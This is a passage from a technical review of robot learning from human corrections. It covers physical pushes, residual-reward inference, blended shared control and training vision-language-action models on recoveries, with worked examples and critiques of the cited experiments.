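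The deformation also changes the part of the path that the robot has already covered. The new path is therefore a guess at how the person would have wanted the whole motion to go, which makes it closer to intended behavior than a recording of what happened after the push. Because the original and deformed paths begin and end in the same places, comparing them avoids the false starting point that can mislead feature matching. However, the person has shown only one point on the new path, and a geometric rule determines the rest.

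The update follows from the noisy-rational model after some simplifying. The learner keeps a single best guess of the weights, and the planned path stands in for all the other paths the person could have chosen. The best guess is then the θ that maximizes

θ · Σ[F(ξ_H) − F(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2α)

where θ₀ is the initial guess and the sum runs over all the pushes so far. The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't depend on θ. Only the second term keeps the weights from growing without limit, so their size depends partly on α and on how long the person pushes. In practice, learning stops when the person stops pushing, which may be when the motion is merely good enough.

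Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup. The robot tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and moved it over a laptop in the third. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control and returned to its old path after each push. With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the other robot's at 1.7, but they found the learning robot no more predictable. The researchers chose the goals and showed participants the desired path beforehand, so the study tested only whether people could convey a given goal. Each task also had only one unknown weight.

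In simulation, Losey and colleagues compared the method with a robot that adopts the deformed path as its new plan. That robot needed more corrections, because each one changed the path only locally. The robot that inferred a reward learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections and needed no more.

### A push that changes two weights

When a robot is learning several weights, a push can teach it something the person didn't mean. Suppose a robot has one weight for carrying a cup low and another for carrying it close to the person, and both start at 0. Raising the first weight to 1 lowers the cup by 10 centimeters, and raising the second to 1 brings it 10 centimeters closer. The person wants the cup 10 centimeters lower but no closer, so the right weights are 1 and 0.

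The person pushes down, but their arm also swings toward their body. The deformed path is 8 centimeters lower and 3 centimeters closer. With distances in units of 10 centimeters and α at 1, the update is:

| Weight | Before | Change | After | Right value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Close to the person | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The robot now carries the cup at nearly the right height but 3 centimeters too close. The person has to push it away again, and that push may tilt or raise the cup.

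Losey and colleagues' remedy is to assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment, and to update only the weight for the feature that changed most. Here the robot would keep the 0.8 and ignore the 0.3. A simulated person whose pushes were noisy and biased toward their own body corrected the robot on an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated all the weights, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The two rules gave the same result when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

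The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If a person means only to lower the cup but moves it 3 centimeters down and 4 centimeters sideways, the rule changes only the weight for sideways movement.

Losey and colleagues also compared the two rules with 12 people and a real arm. When both the cup's height and its angle were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, updating one weight at a time better preserved the angle, but the robot learned the height less well. This may be because the robot learned nothing about height from pushes that tilted the cup more than they lowered it. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction when it updated one weight at a time, but people did not use significantly less force or time.

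Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead describes a method that learns from a series of pushes together. In its example, two robot arms carrying a bag should avoid some cabinets without squashing the bag. A push that moves one arm away from a cabinet might squash the bag until the person has moved the other arm too. A robot that considered only the first push would take it as evidence that the person doesn't mind squashing the bag.

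People may also push the robot too hard. *StROL*, by Mehta, Meng and colleagues, describes a robot that alternates between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it because the person keeps overcorrecting. When the robot is learning a single weight, an update brings its estimate closer to the right value only if the update is in the right direction and less than twice the error. If the estimate is too low by 1, raising it by 1.5 leaves an error of 0.5, but raising it by 2.5 leaves an error of 1.5.

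Their method trains a neural network on simulated clumsy pushes and uses it to adjust each update. In a study with 12 people, participants spent less time correcting the robot, and the robot followed better paths, than with either updating one weight at a time or ignoring pushes that no known feature explains. Some of this advantage probably came from including likely preferences in the network's training, since these covered two of the three tasks. In simulations where the assumed preferences were wrong, the method did about as well as the others.

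### When no known feature explains the push

A person may push the robot for a reason it cannot represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot has no feature for that distance, but the push also happens to bring the robot's cup closer to the table, so the robot learns to keep the cup low.

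Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows about. Let u be the push and u* the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. The person's apparent rationality is

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of directions in which they can push. Suppose the robot knows only about height, and the person pushes 3 newtons down and 4 newtons sideways. The squared size of the push is 25, but 3 newtons straight down, with a squared size of 9, would have lowered the cup just as much. With k at 2, β is about 0.06, so the push was probably about something else. If the sideways part had been only half a newton, β would have been 4. The robot uses β to estimate the probability that the push concerned a known feature, and learns less when this probability is low.

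One study measured which values of β to expect by having 12 people each correct a particular feature on purpose. β was significantly higher when the robot's list included that feature. In a second study, 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks. When the correction concerned a feature missing from the list, the robot's path was significantly better than that of a version that learned equally from every push. When the feature was on the list, the two versions did equally well.

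With this method the robot avoids a false conclusion, but it doesn't find out what the person wanted, so the person has to keep pushing. Mehta and colleagues point out that the robot may also learn nothing from someone whose pushes are always clumsy.

The check also misses some false explanations. In the lane-edge example, a learner without a term for the risk of leaving the road inferred that the supervisor hated being off center. Steering back toward the center reduces the offset efficiently, so β would be high and the learner would accept the wrong explanation. The method detects a missing feature only if the person's input would be an inefficient way to change the features the learner already has.

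### Inferring only the difference

The update rule for pushes leaves a feature's weight at its initial value unless a push changes that feature. More generally, a learner can keep the robot's existing objective and infer only a *residual reward*, the difference between that objective and the person's. *MEReQ* (maximum-entropy residual-Q inverse reinforcement learning; Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) does this for takeovers. Supervisors take full control, but the learner still interprets their actions relative to the robot's existing objective, as it does with pushes.

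The person's reward is

r_person = r + θ_R · f_R

Here r is the reward behind the robot's existing policy, f_R is a list of features on which the person may disagree with it, and θ_R is their weights. The learner doesn't need to know r. It assumes that the existing policy π is the best one for r, apart from some random variation, so that log π(a | s) shows how π ranks the actions in each state. RIFT uses an earlier policy in a similar way to break ties. Leaving out scaling constants, the new policy's probabilities are proportional to

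exp(Q_R(s, a) + log π(a | s))

where Q_R(s, a) is the long-run value that the residual reward adds. Training alternates between adjusting θ_R by feature matching and updating the policy. It ends when the supervisor is in control for less than a set share of the time.

In the driving test, the existing policy changed lanes freely to make progress in simulated highway traffic, but the supervisor wanted the car in the rightmost lane. In the robot test, an arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal, and the supervisor wanted it to push near the bottom so the bottle wouldn't tip over. The table shows the average number of steps of human control, over three runs, that each method needed before people were in control less than 5 percent of the time.

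| Method | Simulated highway | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Residual reward | 654 | 423 |
| Full reward, starting from the existing policy | 1,270 | 564 |
| Full reward, starting from a random policy | 2,482 | 879 |

Chen and colleagues compared their residual method with HG-DAgger only in tests with simulated experts. On the bottle task, where they knew the expert's reward, the expert scored −116 on average. The residual method scored −141, HG-DAgger scored −158, and inferring the full reward from the existing policy scored −214.

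The learner can also treat the robot's uninterrupted actions as human data, leaving out those just before each takeover. Without this addition, the simulated bottle task required about 3,300 expert steps instead of 2,300, but the highway task required no more than before. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to less random variation in the data. Adding these actions may also reduce the bias in feature matching that occurs when the human steps begin after a mistake.

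For example, suppose a step in the right lane scores 1, the middle lane 0.5 and the left lane 0. A supervisor takes over in the left lane and spends one step there, one in the middle lane and two in the right lane, for an average score of 0.625. A learner that matched this average would spend much of its time outside the right lane. Adding 12 uninterrupted steps in the right lane raises the average to about 0.91.

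### What the existing objective leaves uncorrected

The residual method keeps any behavior of the existing policy that nobody corrects. Suppose that policy follows other cars too closely in rain, but every supervised drive takes place in dry weather. The learner has no evidence for a residual in rain, so the new policy will follow too closely there as well. Inferring a full reward wouldn't reveal the right distance either, but it wouldn't bias the learner toward the wrong one.

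If the supervisor sees the tailgating and lets it pass, also training on uninterrupted driving makes matters worse, because the learner treats the tailgating as approved. If the learner's feature list, f_R, doesn't include following distance, the learner can't represent an objection to tailgating even after many takeovers.

The residual method also treats the existing policy's mistakes as preferences. A policy trained on few examples might choose the wrong action 90 percent of the time in some unusual state. The method then scores the wrong action ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, above the right one. The new policy favors the right action only if the residual raises its score relative to the wrong one by more than that. If the existing policy chose the wrong action 99.9 percent of the time, the difference would be 6.9 points. The method therefore works best when the existing policy is good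 at everything except what the supervisor wants to change, as it was on the highway.

### Blending instead of switching

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, use shared control to collect better training data. When the operator corrects the robot, it carries out

a = (1 − b) · a_h + b · a_r

where a_h is the human's action, a_r is the robot's, and b is the robot's share of control. HG-DAgger is the case where b is 0 during a correction. The robot's share is larger when the two actions point in similar directions and when the situation resembles its training data. It is smaller when the operator's input is large, which Smith and colleagues interpret as a sign that the operator wants a faster correction. The robot calculates b separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, since operators rarely control all of them at once. It then trains on the blended actions.

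Two of the researchers acted as operators and collected five rounds of corrections with each method. The resulting policies reached these success rates without help:

| Task | BlenDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds (real) | 50% | 15% |
| Putting a can in a cupboard (real) | 70% | 40% |
| Making coffee (simulated) | 27% | 19% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulated) | 12% | 5% |
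| Picking up and placing an object (simulated) | about 90% | about 90% |

Each policy had only 20 trials per real task, and the difference on the first task was 10 successes to 3. In another study, 14 novices finished tasks faster and spent fewer steps correcting the robot when control was blended. Policies trained on the novices' data did better with BlenDAgger in three of four comparisons, but the gains were smaller than with the researchers' data.

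### Smoothness and exaggeration

Blending made corrections smoother, with jumps in the robot's action at the start and end of a correction 57 percent smaller than with HG-DAgger. The corrected motions were also 14 percent closer to the training data. Much of that data consists of ordinary demonstrations, so the motions may also have been closer to intended behavior. But a policy trained on the same data supplied about half of each blended action, so the motions would have moved toward the data even if the operator had wanted something else.

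Sharing control could also make people exaggerate their commands. Suppose the robot's share is always one half, and it is commanding a move to the right at 2 centimeters per second. An operator who wants to move left at 1 centimeter per second has to command 4, which contributes 2 to the left after blending, while the robot contributes 1 to the right. A learner that copies the operator's command will move four times too fast, while one that copies the blended action will move at the right speed. But an operator who wanted to move left at 4 centimeters per second could produce the same recording, and then the blended action would be much too slow. The operator's next commands may distinguish the two cases, because an operator who wanted 1 would keep the command steady, while one who wanted 4 would push harder.

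Smith and colleagues tested several of these choices on the coffee task. Training on the human's part alone gave success rates of 0, 5 and 23 percent over three rounds, compared with 8, 15 and 27 percent for training on blended actions. By the third round, the gap was no larger than the variation between training runs. When the human and robot each had a fixed half share of control, the success rate after three rounds was 15 percent. Operators then needed 1.15 seconds to get the robot moving roughly as they commanded, compared with 0.20 seconds with BlenDAgger's adjustable share.

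The adjustable share removes much of the need to exaggerate corrections, because pushing against the robot gives the operator almost full control. Slowing the robot is harder. Suppose it is moving at 30 percent of full speed in a familiar situation, and the operator pushes in the same direction at 20 percent. By Smith and colleagues' formula, the robot keeps about 91 percent of the control and slows only to 29 percent. To slow it further, the operator might have to push backward for a moment, and the training data would then include a backward motion that was meant only to slow the robot.

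People may also push harder because they feel the robot isn't responding. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) found that assistance reduced the effort of controlling a robot but weakened people's feeling of control. One participant in Bajcsy and colleagues' study thought the robot sometimes switched to another mode if they pushed hard enough. However, the two experienced operators in Smith and colleagues' tests don't seem to have exaggerated their inputs overall. The total size of their inputs was similar with blended and full control, and the data favored no difference over a difference by a factor of about 3.6. Smith and colleagues don't report this comparison for the novices, who had more to learn about how the robot would respond.

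## What training on recoveries does to ordinary performance

A robot that trains on recoveries should get better at recovering, but it may no longer do the task as well from its usual starting states. A single success rate can't distinguish these two effects.

Suppose a robot makes a serious mistake in a share p of its runs and repairs a share r of those mistakes. From the usual start, its success rate is

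success = (1 − p) + p · r

Two robots can succeed equally often even if one makes more mistakes. A robot that errs in 60 percent of runs and never recovers succeeds 40 percent of the time, as does one that errs in 80 percent of runs and recovers in a quarter of them. Training on recoveries could even raise the success rate while making errors more frequent. If the share of runs with an error rises from 60 to 90 percent, and the share of those runs in which the robot recovers rises from 10 to 50 percent, the success rate rises from 46 to 55 percent.

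Measuring r requires a second test that starts from failures. All the policies need to start from the same failures, because those of a policy that rarely fails may be harder to escape than those of a policy that fails often. Researchers also need a control, since a gain might come from the extra updates rather than the recoveries. A fair control is a copy of the same model trained with the same number of updates on ordinary demonstrations.

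### Recovery improves and ordinary performance falls

*FailPoint-X* includes both tests and this control. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on 2,520 demonstrations of simulated household tasks. They then let it attempt ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a book in a desk caddy, at five levels of difficulty. They selected 629 failures from these attempts, 245 for training and 384 for testing.

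One person watched the failures and marked the interval, usually half a second to two seconds long, in which each began. For each training failure, a computer picked ten random moments from the interval and restored the simulation to each one. The same person then took over and finished the task, trying again from the same moment if the attempt failed. This produced 2,400 successful recoveries in 14 hours of active control, and 2,320 of them went into training. Half the recoveries took more than 16 seconds. Each one continued until the task was complete, so the recordings contain a good deal of ordinary work as well as repairs, though none begins at the task's usual starting state.

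Each trained version of the model received 12,134 updates. It had one minute to complete the task, starting from the middle of a marked failure interval in the recovery test and from the usual start in the ordinary test. The ordinary test also had a stricter limit, which allowed 10 percent more time than the average demonstration.

| Training | Recovery | Ordinary success, one minute | Ordinary success, strict limit |
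|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| More demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Cloning of recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Cloning of recoveries and demonstrations, half each | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |
| Recoveries and failures, weighted by estimated value | 53.5% | 19.7% | 2.3% |

The recovery column covers the three easier levels and the other columns all five.

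More training on demonstrations barely changed recovery, so extra updates don't explain the improvement. Cloning recoveries beat this control by 29.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 17 to 45. Results ranged from a slight loss on one task to a 74-point gain on another. By difficulty, the gain was largest on failures that the original model never escaped in three tries. The model trained on recoveries recovered from these 46.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for the control.

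The cloned version succeeded less often from the usual start than the original model on all ten tasks, and on five it never succeeded. Across all five levels, its success rate from the usual start was 14 percent, compared with 44 percent for the original model, while its success rate from a failure was 46 percent, compared with 17 percent.

The control does not show whether recoveries were the best use of the operator's time, because 14 hours of new demonstrations might have helped too. The results for ordinary starts are also exploratory, because the researchers adopted the one-minute limit after seeing some of the results. However, the loss is even larger under the strict limit, which they had set in advance.

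### Slow commands, lost skills or a mistaken idea of the task

Part of the loss came from the operator's device. The operator steered the robot with a SpaceMouse, a knob pushed and twisted by hand, and its settings capped each movement command at a quarter of the full range. The people who recorded the demonstrations had used virtual-reality controllers and exceeded that cap on 19 to 25 percent of steps in each direction. The cloned version copied the operator's slower pace. When it succeeded from the usual start, it typically took 1.77 times as long as the average demonstration, while the original model took about as long as the demonstration.

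The strict limit therefore mostly measures speed for these versions of the model. Of the cloned version's 61 ordinary successes, 59 came too late to count. Mixing in demonstrations hardly helped under this limit because 108 of the mixed version's 120 successes also came too late.

Slowness doesn't seem to explain the whole loss under the one-minute limit, however. The original model completed 23.8 percent of ordinary runs within 20 seconds. A model that did the same things at a third of the speed would therefore complete 23.8 percent within a minute, but the cloned version completed only 14.0 percent. It ran out of time on 73.5 percent of starts, yet its success rate rose by only 2.8 points in the last 20 seconds, so many of the unfinished runs were probably stuck or off course. The researchers can't tell how many, because they didn't record the model's commands in the ordinary test. They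 conclude that the loss is not pure forgetting, which still seems right.

Forgetting here means that training on new data changes parameters that an older skill depended on. The original model recovered in all three tries from 24 of the easier test failures. From these, the cloned version succeeded 79 percent of the time and the control 86 percent, so the cloned version kept most of what the original model could do in the middle of a task. Its performance dropped much more from the usual start, which may mean that it forgot mainly what the recoveries left out, though 24 failures are too few to be sure.

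The cloned version may also have learned a mistaken idea of the task, in which an ordinary scene is a failure that needs repair. It might, for example, let go of a securely held object to grasp it again. Jiang and colleagues counted such needless recovery motions, and the model car trained with HG-DAgger drove jerkily. The FailPoint-X researchers did not look for these motions, so their results neither support nor rule out this explanation. They also measured success rates and did not infer a reward, so the loss doesn't show that a learner would misjudge what the operator wanted.

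The size of the loss could well differ in other settings, since the experiment used one model, one operator and one training run per method, all in simulation. The takeover times were also unusual, because the computer chose them from intervals in which the failure was already beginning. A watching supervisor might have stepped in sooner. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, early corrections led to far fewer needless motions, so earlier takeovers might have reduced ordinary performance less.

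### Experiments that found little or no loss

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on recoveries caused almost no change in ordinary performance. Four operators recorded 3,184 recoveries from failures of several robot models. The researchers trained two vision-language-action models on a mixture of these recoveries and ordinary demonstrations, with recoveries making up 40 percent of the recorded time.

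| Model | Ordinary success, before and after | Recovery, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 86.5% → 87.2% | 17.8% → 21.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% → 96.6% | 23.0% → 25.4% |

The paper's text gives OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate before training as 20.8 percent, but its results for the four groups of tasks average 23.0 percent. No control model received the same amount of training on demonstrations, so the 50,000 extra updates could explain gains this small.

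Liu and colleagues conclude that the models don't apply what they learned about recovery to mistakes in ordinary runs. Based on the formula above, their data probably can't show this. GR00T failed 13.5 percent of ordinary runs while repairing 17.8 percent of its mistakes, which implies a mistake in about 16.4 percent of runs. If it repaired 21.2 percent after training on recoveries, its success rate should rise to 87.1 percent, and the measured rate was 87.2. For OpenVLA-OFT, which rarely fails, the expected gain is only about 0.1 points. If the test failures resemble those in ordinary runs, as this calculation assumes, even complete transfer would have barely changed the success rates.

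It is less clear why the models in LIBERO-RECOVER kept their ordinary performance when the half-and-half mixture in FailPoint-X lost 16.5 points. One likely reason is that they learned less from the recoveries. They gained 2 to 3 points in recovery, whereas the mixed version in FailPoint-X beat its control by 23 points. Even after training, they often attempted the ordinary action without first moving an obstacle or setting an object upright, as the task required. The FailPoint-X mixture also combined two devices with very different speeds, and a model that has to average fast and slow commands may do neither well. The time limits don't explain the difference, since both experiments allowed about 3.4 times the length of an average demonstration.

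Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *RePO-VLA* that training on complete recordings of failure and recovery can severely reduce ordinary success, and that removing the failure can prevent this. They trained a two-armed robot on 200 demonstrations and 50 recoveries for each of four tasks. After training on demonstrations alone, the robot folded a towel in 40 percent of ordinary trials. When they added the complete recordings, it never succeeded. When they kept only the correction from each recording, success returned to 40 percent. Across the four tasks, adding these trimmed recoveries raised success from 25 to 42.5 percent in ordinary trials, and from 20 to 37.5 percent when a person disturbed the robot during the task.

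Training on complete recordings probably did harm because the robot copied the mistakes in them. Liufu and colleagues suggest instead that the robot learned to treat the mistake as a cue for the correction, but their policy receives only the current camera images and has no memory of what came before. Their main real-robot results come from 10 trials per task, so a drop from 40 percent to zero is a difference of only four successes.

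In FailPoint-X, the cloned recordings began at the takeover and contained only human actions, so copying the robot's mistakes can't explain the loss. Trimming the recordings therefore isn't enough to protect ordinary performance. The robot in RePO-VLA also kept training on four demonstrations for every recovery, which may have mattered as much as the trimming.

### Mixing and reweighting

Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius, the method in *Robot Learning on the Job*, both give takeovers more weight in training than their share of the recorded data. Both depend on the robot's uninterrupted actions being worth repeating. Sirius also excludes the robot's last steps before a takeover, so the engineer has to know roughly how long the operator takes to react.

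As in the example of the dirty camera, the share of recoveries in the training data affects how a model interprets ambiguous images. Suppose a camera image is four times as common during failures as during ordinary work, and the robot spends 5 percent of its time in failures. When this image appears, the odds that something has gone wrong are 20 to 95, a chance of about 17 percent. If half of the training examples come from failures, the odds in the data are 4 to 1, a chance of 80 percent, and the robot will attempt a repair most of the time it sees the image.

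Giving the recoveries one nineteenth of their weight would remove this bias. But they would then make up only 5 percent of the effective training data, and the robot might not learn to recover at all. In FailPoint-X, even the half-and-half mixture reduced recovery by 6.7 points compared with recoveries alone. The right weight also changes during training, because a robot that makes fewer mistakes spends less time in failures. No single share is likely to suit every robot. TakeVLA, which used a different model, a programmed expert and much shorter takeovers, drove best when takeovers made up 20 percent of its data.

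The other half of the mixture matters too. FailPoint-X used old demonstrations, whereas Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius also use the robot's recent steps, which run at the robot's own speed and include the beginnings of tasks. The experiment did not test either method's weights, so it is not evidence that they would fail.

### Labeling good and bad actions

An engineer can also keep all the data and tell the model which actions were good. RECAP, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, trains on demonstrations, the robot's own runs and human corrections together. It relies on estimates of each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behavior from the same state:

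A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of the state under the usual behavior. During training, the policy receives information about the advantage as an extra input. After training, the engineer runs the policy with that input set to "good".

Steering back from the lane edge therefore has a high advantage even though the lane edge has a low value. The method assumes accurate value estimates. It also doesn't help when camera images of the lane edge and the center look the same, because hard steering is then labeled "good" in both places.

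Liufu and colleagues use similar labels. Successful runs and effective corrections get a value of 1, the mistakes before a correction get 0, and the actions in a failed run get a value that falls toward its end. With four times the original number of recoveries, a robot trained with these labels folded the towel in 70 percent of ordinary trials, compared with 20 percent for a robot trained without them. At the original data size, however, the labels worked no better than trimmed recoveries alone. The robot also doesn't seem to have fully learned to separate good behavior from bad. It still folded the towel in 14 of 30 trials when the researchers set the label to 0, compared with 22 of 30 when they set it to 1.

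In the same paper, Liufu and colleagues reproduced the part of RECAP that learns from recorded data. With 100 recoveries, their reproduction raised average ordinary success on two tasks from 35 to 75 percent, and success under disturbance from 20 to 60 percent. Their own method reached 70 and 65 percent, a difference of one trial in 20 on each measure.

### Learning values from failures

The value-based version in FailPoint-X uses estimated advantage differently. It gives a reward of +1 at the end of each recovery and −1 at the end of each failed stretch of robot behavior, estimates values from these rewards, and then copies actions with a high advantage more often. This assumes that the learner can learn from the failures which actions to avoid. Ordinary success was 5.7 points higher than with plain cloning. Recovery was 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

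The estimates were less reliable than the method requires. The researchers expected recoveries to receive more weight on average than actions leading into a failure, but recoveries averaged 1.54 and those actions averaged 5.63. Recoveries still supplied 95 percent of the training examples because there were so many more of them.

They also tried using the values at run time, with no further training. The cloned version proposed 32 short sequences of actions, and the robot carried out the one with the highest estimated value. Recovery fell to 40.7 percent and ordinary success to 2.7 percent. When the robot instead carried out the first of the 32 proposals, recovery was 52.1 percent and ordinary success 14.6 percent, so selecting by estimated value caused the drop. The estimates tended to be higher for larger movements, and the two networks that produced them gave the same proposal the highest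 value only 29 percent of the time.

The small gain in ordinary success may come from training on the robot's own actions, a simpler explanation than better values. The failed stretches contain such actions from just before things went wrong, at the original speed. Across the three versions of FailPoint-X trained with value weights, ordinary success rose with the share of these actions: 11.2 percent with none, 14.4 percent at a 1.4 percent share, and 19.7 percent at a 5.3 percent share. The versions differ in other ways, and plain cloning reached 14.0 percent with none of these actions. But the pattern is still consistent with the reasoning behind Intervention Weighted Regression, that a robot keeps its ordinary behavior better when it also trains on its own steps.

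### A separate policy for recovery

A robot could avoid the conflict by using one policy for the task and another for recovery. If the engineer keeps recordings of recoveries out of the task policy's training, those recordings can't overwrite the ordinary skill. But the engineer then needs a reliable rule for switching between the two policies.

In *Recova*'s simulated tests, a recovery program takes over late, when the task policy has used up its allotted steps or, in one set of tests, when progress stalls. It therefore has little opportunity to interrupt a run that would have succeeded. The average success rate of 78.8 percent across six settings includes tasks that the recovery program finished, so it measures the two together and gives little indication of how well the task policy performs alone.

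Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, switch earlier, while a robot is still learning by trial and error. Their system estimates the value V of the robot's situation, from 0 to 1 at success, and calculates a risk from recent progress. Leaving out the lower weight of older steps, it is

risk = (1 − V) · Σ (ε − ΔV)

where ΔV is the gain in value at each recent step and ε is the gain one would expect. If ε is 0.02 and the robot makes no progress for ten steps, the risk is 0.1 when V is 0.5, but only 0.02 when V is 0.9. When the predicted risk is high enough, the system looks up a similar past takeover and finds a good state that the robot reached afterward. A recovery policy, cloned from earlier recoveries, then steers toward that state.

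The rule treats a lack of progress as a sign of trouble, so it could trigger a needless recovery when a robot has to work slowly for a while, for instance to align a plug. On five real tasks, with 20 test runs each, average success was 88 percent, compared with 81 percent for HIL-SERL, a method in which people take over during training. People controlled the robot for 14.6 percent of training steps, compared with 34.3 percent under HIL-SERL. The recovery steps also enter the task policy's training data, so the separation is not complete. But the task policy learns from them through the reward for completing the task, so it should be less likely to copy recovery where it isn't useful.

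Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene++* that a fixed switching rule stops suiting the task policy as the policy improves. Their new system learns when to switch while the task policy is training, and it chooses between returning to a demonstrated path and running a program written for the task. In their own tests on five tasks, it averaged 89.7 percent success, with people in control less than 1 percent of the time. UniIntervene and HIL-SERL both averaged 83.7 percent.

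Frequent help can make it hard to tell how good the task policy has become, since the helper may have done most of the work in an assisted success. Lin and colleagues therefore make the task policy act without automated help for some stretches and compare its progress with a demonstration. These stretches get longer if the policy passes this check several times in a row and shorter if it strays too far from the demonstrated path.
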